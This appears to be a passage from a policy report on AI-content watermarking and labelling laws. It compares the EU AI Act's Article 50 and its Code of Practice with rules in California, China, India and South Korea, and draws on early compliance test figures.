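The evidence on images is more mixed. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own image models marked their output in 2025, before the EU required it, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested. Fear of losing users did not stop the large companies. A well-known company has a reputation to protect, but an app that doesn't name its model may gain nothing from a mark.

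Adobe is another exception, since it adopted Content Credentials without running a large social network. Many of its customers are photographers and designers, who benefit when they can prove where a picture came from. Customers' interests may also explain why OpenAI began attaching signed records to its images in 2024 but withheld its text watermark. People who pass off AI output as their own have much to lose from a mark, and they were probably a larger share of ChatGPT's users than of the people making pictures with OpenAI's tools.

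Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own generators in 2025, even though they also owned the platforms. A company can therefore have an incentive to adopt a defence and still not make it work.

Platforms also have a reason to label cautiously, because wrong labels annoy the people whose posts they depend on, while people who post fakes rarely complain that a label is missing. Meta changed its labelling policy in 2024 after users complained that it was marking genuine photographs as AI-made because they had been retouched with AI tools.

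### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider offers an AI system under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses such a system in its work, as an advertising agency might.

Providers must mark AI-made sound, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input are exempt.

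Deployers have to tell people when they publish a deepfake. They also have to disclose AI-made text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Art and satire have lighter requirements. An invisible mark does not satisfy the deployer's duty, because the Commission requires a clear, visible notice on deepfakes, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*.

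People who use AI for purely personal reasons are not deployers, so Article 50 does not require someone who posts a fake video as a private joke to label it. A platform that only hosts other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer of what they upload, so it has no duty under Article 50 to mark or label those posts. The EU's Digital Services Act mentions prominent deepfake labels as one way for the largest platforms to reduce serious risks, but this is weaker than a duty to read the marks on every upload.

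Developers of models can also fall outside the duty to mark, because it applies to systems, the products that people use, and not to models themselves. If Mistral's chatbot makes pictures with a Black Forest Labs model, Mistral has to ensure that they carry a mark. A developer that publishes a model for others to download has no such duty unless it also runs its own app. A developer that publishes a complete system free of charge still has the duty, because the Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to Article 50.

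The law therefore puts the duty on the companies that most often failed to mark images in 2025. Many image apps dropped the watermarking step that came with the model they used and must now add their own mark. Regulators will have to find and check hundreds of small companies instead of a few developers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar division of responsibility, though not for watermarks. One developer sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, which bear the cost when the AI causes harm. The developer may spend too little on safety because the fees it negotiates do not reflect the full benefit to its customers. A minimum standard for either the developer or the businesses raises safety spending, but a strict one lowers profits and may drive the developer out of the market. This suggests that a watermarking duty on apps alone could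 give model developers some reason to build in a mark, since their customers would value it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to MacroPolo Archive's *The EU's AI Watermark Mandate Is Here. Now What?* (2026). Meta's documents suggest that companies compare such figures with the revenue at stake. Suppose 30 percent of users did cut back because of a watermark, and revenue fell in proportion. If those users cut back by a tenth, the company would lose 3 percent of its revenue, and if they cut back further, it would lose more than the maximum fine. But those users were imagining a rival without a watermark. If the law also binds rivals, far fewer users should cut back, and a smaller fine should be enough.

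Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Article 50 does not prescribe a method, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code that companies can follow. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the first section covers marking by providers and the second covers labelling by deployers, with an optional EU icon. Signing is voluntary, but Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* calls the code "important in practice". Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) says that companies that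 follow the code are presumed to comply with the law, and that others can comply in other ways.

According to the European Commission (2026), the number of signatories grew from about 190 at the end of July 2026 to 266 by November 18. Of these, 103 signed the first section and 219 signed the second, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers. Many of the other signatories are small firms, advertising agencies and news sites.

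The November list does not include Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, ElevenLabs, Luma, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI or xAI. Article 50 still binds those that offer AI systems in the EU. Signing was a poor guide to which companies marked their files. In the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, files from Adobe, Runway, xAI, ByteDance's CapCut and Kling AI all carried a machine-readable mark, although none of these companies had signed. Among the companies missing from the list, only Luma's files lacked one.

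No large social network signed the section on labels. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn, signed only as providers. That is consistent with the law, because they are not deployers of what their users upload. But it means the code has little influence over the platforms most people see.

### California, China, India and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU's rule. It covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users worldwide. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and sound the systems make, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. Unlike the EU's rule, the act does not cover text. A company that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the marking function, which addresses the loss of marks when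 a system passes from a developer to its customers.

A second California law, AB 853, extends these duties to more companies from January 1, 2027. Large platforms will have to check uploads for standard provenance data, let users see it, and avoid knowingly removing it where technically feasible. Sites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly supply ones that omit the required disclosures, which could cover unmarked models on sites such as Hugging Face. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users of new devices record where a picture came from. During hearings on the law, industry representatives objected that ordinary compression can remove provenance data, as Nemecek and colleagues note in their paper on standards. That is true, but a platform can read the data before compressing the file.

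China went further, and earlier. Since September 1, 2025, companies that generate AI content have had to add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and tell users what they found, in one of three ways:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-made.
- If it does not, but the uploader declares that the file is AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made.
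- If neither applies but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI.

The Chinese rules also forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging a label. But a user can ask a generator for a file without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file's metadata, which a deceiver can easily remove.

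India's rules took effect on February 20, 2026. Services that let people make synthetic images, video or sound must label them visibly and embed permanent metadata where feasible, and may not let users remove the label or metadata. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether a file is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label files they confirm are synthetic. The government dropped a draft requirement that the label cover a tenth of the picture.

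South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it, mark the output, and put a clear notice on realistic fakes. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. That is too little to change a large company's commercial decisions, so the law depends mainly on companies' willingness to comply.

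The laws cover different steps of the chain from generator to viewer:

| Law | Generator adds a mark | Mark survives the upload | Platform checks for marks | Who must show a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, including text | No duty | No duty | Deployers, on deepfakes and some text |
| California | Yes, except text | Platforms may not knowingly strip it, from 2027 | Yes, from 2027 | Large platforms, from 2027 |
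| China | Yes, including text | Malicious removal banned | Yes | Generators and platforms |
| India | Yes, except text | Generators may not let users remove it | Large platforms check uploaders' declarations | Generators and large platforms |
| South Korea | Yes, including text | No duty | No duty | Generators |

The effect of a labelling law depends on which steps it covers. In the September 2026 tests, 15 of 17 files from large tools (88 percent) had a machine-readable mark, and platforms labelled 34 of the 52 marked uploads (65 percent). At those rates, about 58 percent of all files from these tools would get a label. If the EU's law made every generator add a mark and platforms did no better, the figure would rise to 65 percent. If platforms labelled every marked file and generators did no better, it would rise to 88 percent. For these tools, requiring platforms to label marked files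 would therefore add about four times as much coverage as requiring generators to add marks.

The advantage of a platform duty nearly disappears with the 2025 figures. That year, 38 percent of image systems added a mark and platforms labelled 33 percent of the test posts. Coverage would have risen from 13 percent to 33 if every system had added a mark, and to 38 if platforms had labelled every marked post. Small apps and downloadable models still resemble that earlier market more than the one in the September test, so a law needs to cover both marking and labelling to reach them.

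### First evidence on compliance

InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that the main AI companies responded to the August deadline with text watermarks and signed metadata. Under the same rule, Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, while OpenAI chose to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, by default only for eligible users in the EU. OpenAI's rollout takes place over several weeks from October 5.

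OpenAI's text watermark is off by default for businesses that use its programming interface, but they can switch it on in any country. This leaves the decision to the companies that build the apps, which are often also the providers with the legal duty. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and says it wanted a phased approach. By contrast, its SynthID watermark on images is not limited to the EU.

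If OpenAI applies the text watermark based on the user's location, an operator outside the EU can produce unmarked articles in German for German readers. One country's strict rules on phone numbers can be avoided in the same way on platforms that hide users' numbers. Even inside the EU, the watermark would mainly catch people who paste ChatGPT's text with few changes.

Regulators would find it hard to judge whether a mark this fragile is good enough. A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed methods of marking text on criteria including how well they identify AI writing, survive editing and resist forgery, and called the existing techniques promising. But neither the law nor the code sets a minimum score. Nemecek and colleagues report that the code doesn't require a particular technique because no single one yet has all four of the properties in Article 50, so providers test their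 marks by their own methods.

They illustrated the problem with a small test of their own, making five items in each medium with freely available watermarks from Google and Meta, then applying ordinary changes such as paraphrasing, added noise or a different playback speed. The detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 original text and sound items but in only 1 of 20 altered ones. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered items. The samples are tiny, and the text came from a small open model instead of Gemini, but the gap between the media is wide. A company could meet a demanding standard for images today that might be impossible to meet for text.

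Access to detectors is another weak point. In August 2026, seven of the 13 companies that Indicator and WITNESS examined under California's new law appeared to have no public detector of their own. The law explicitly requires a free tool, so this is the clearest early evidence of non-compliance. The EU's code is less demanding. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide who may use their text detectors.

Different national standards may also limit a mark's usefulness. Platforms labelled only one of seven uploads from the Chinese generator Kling AI in September, perhaps because its metadata followed China's format. A company can therefore follow its own country's rule and still produce files that platforms elsewhere do not recognise.

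The September test took place during the EU's transition period, so even Luma's unmarked files may have been lawful if its product was already on the market in August. That defence ended on December 2, so the same test would now be a fairer measure of compliance. From January, testers can also check platforms in California by uploading a file with a signed record, looking for a notice, and downloading the file to see whether the record remains.
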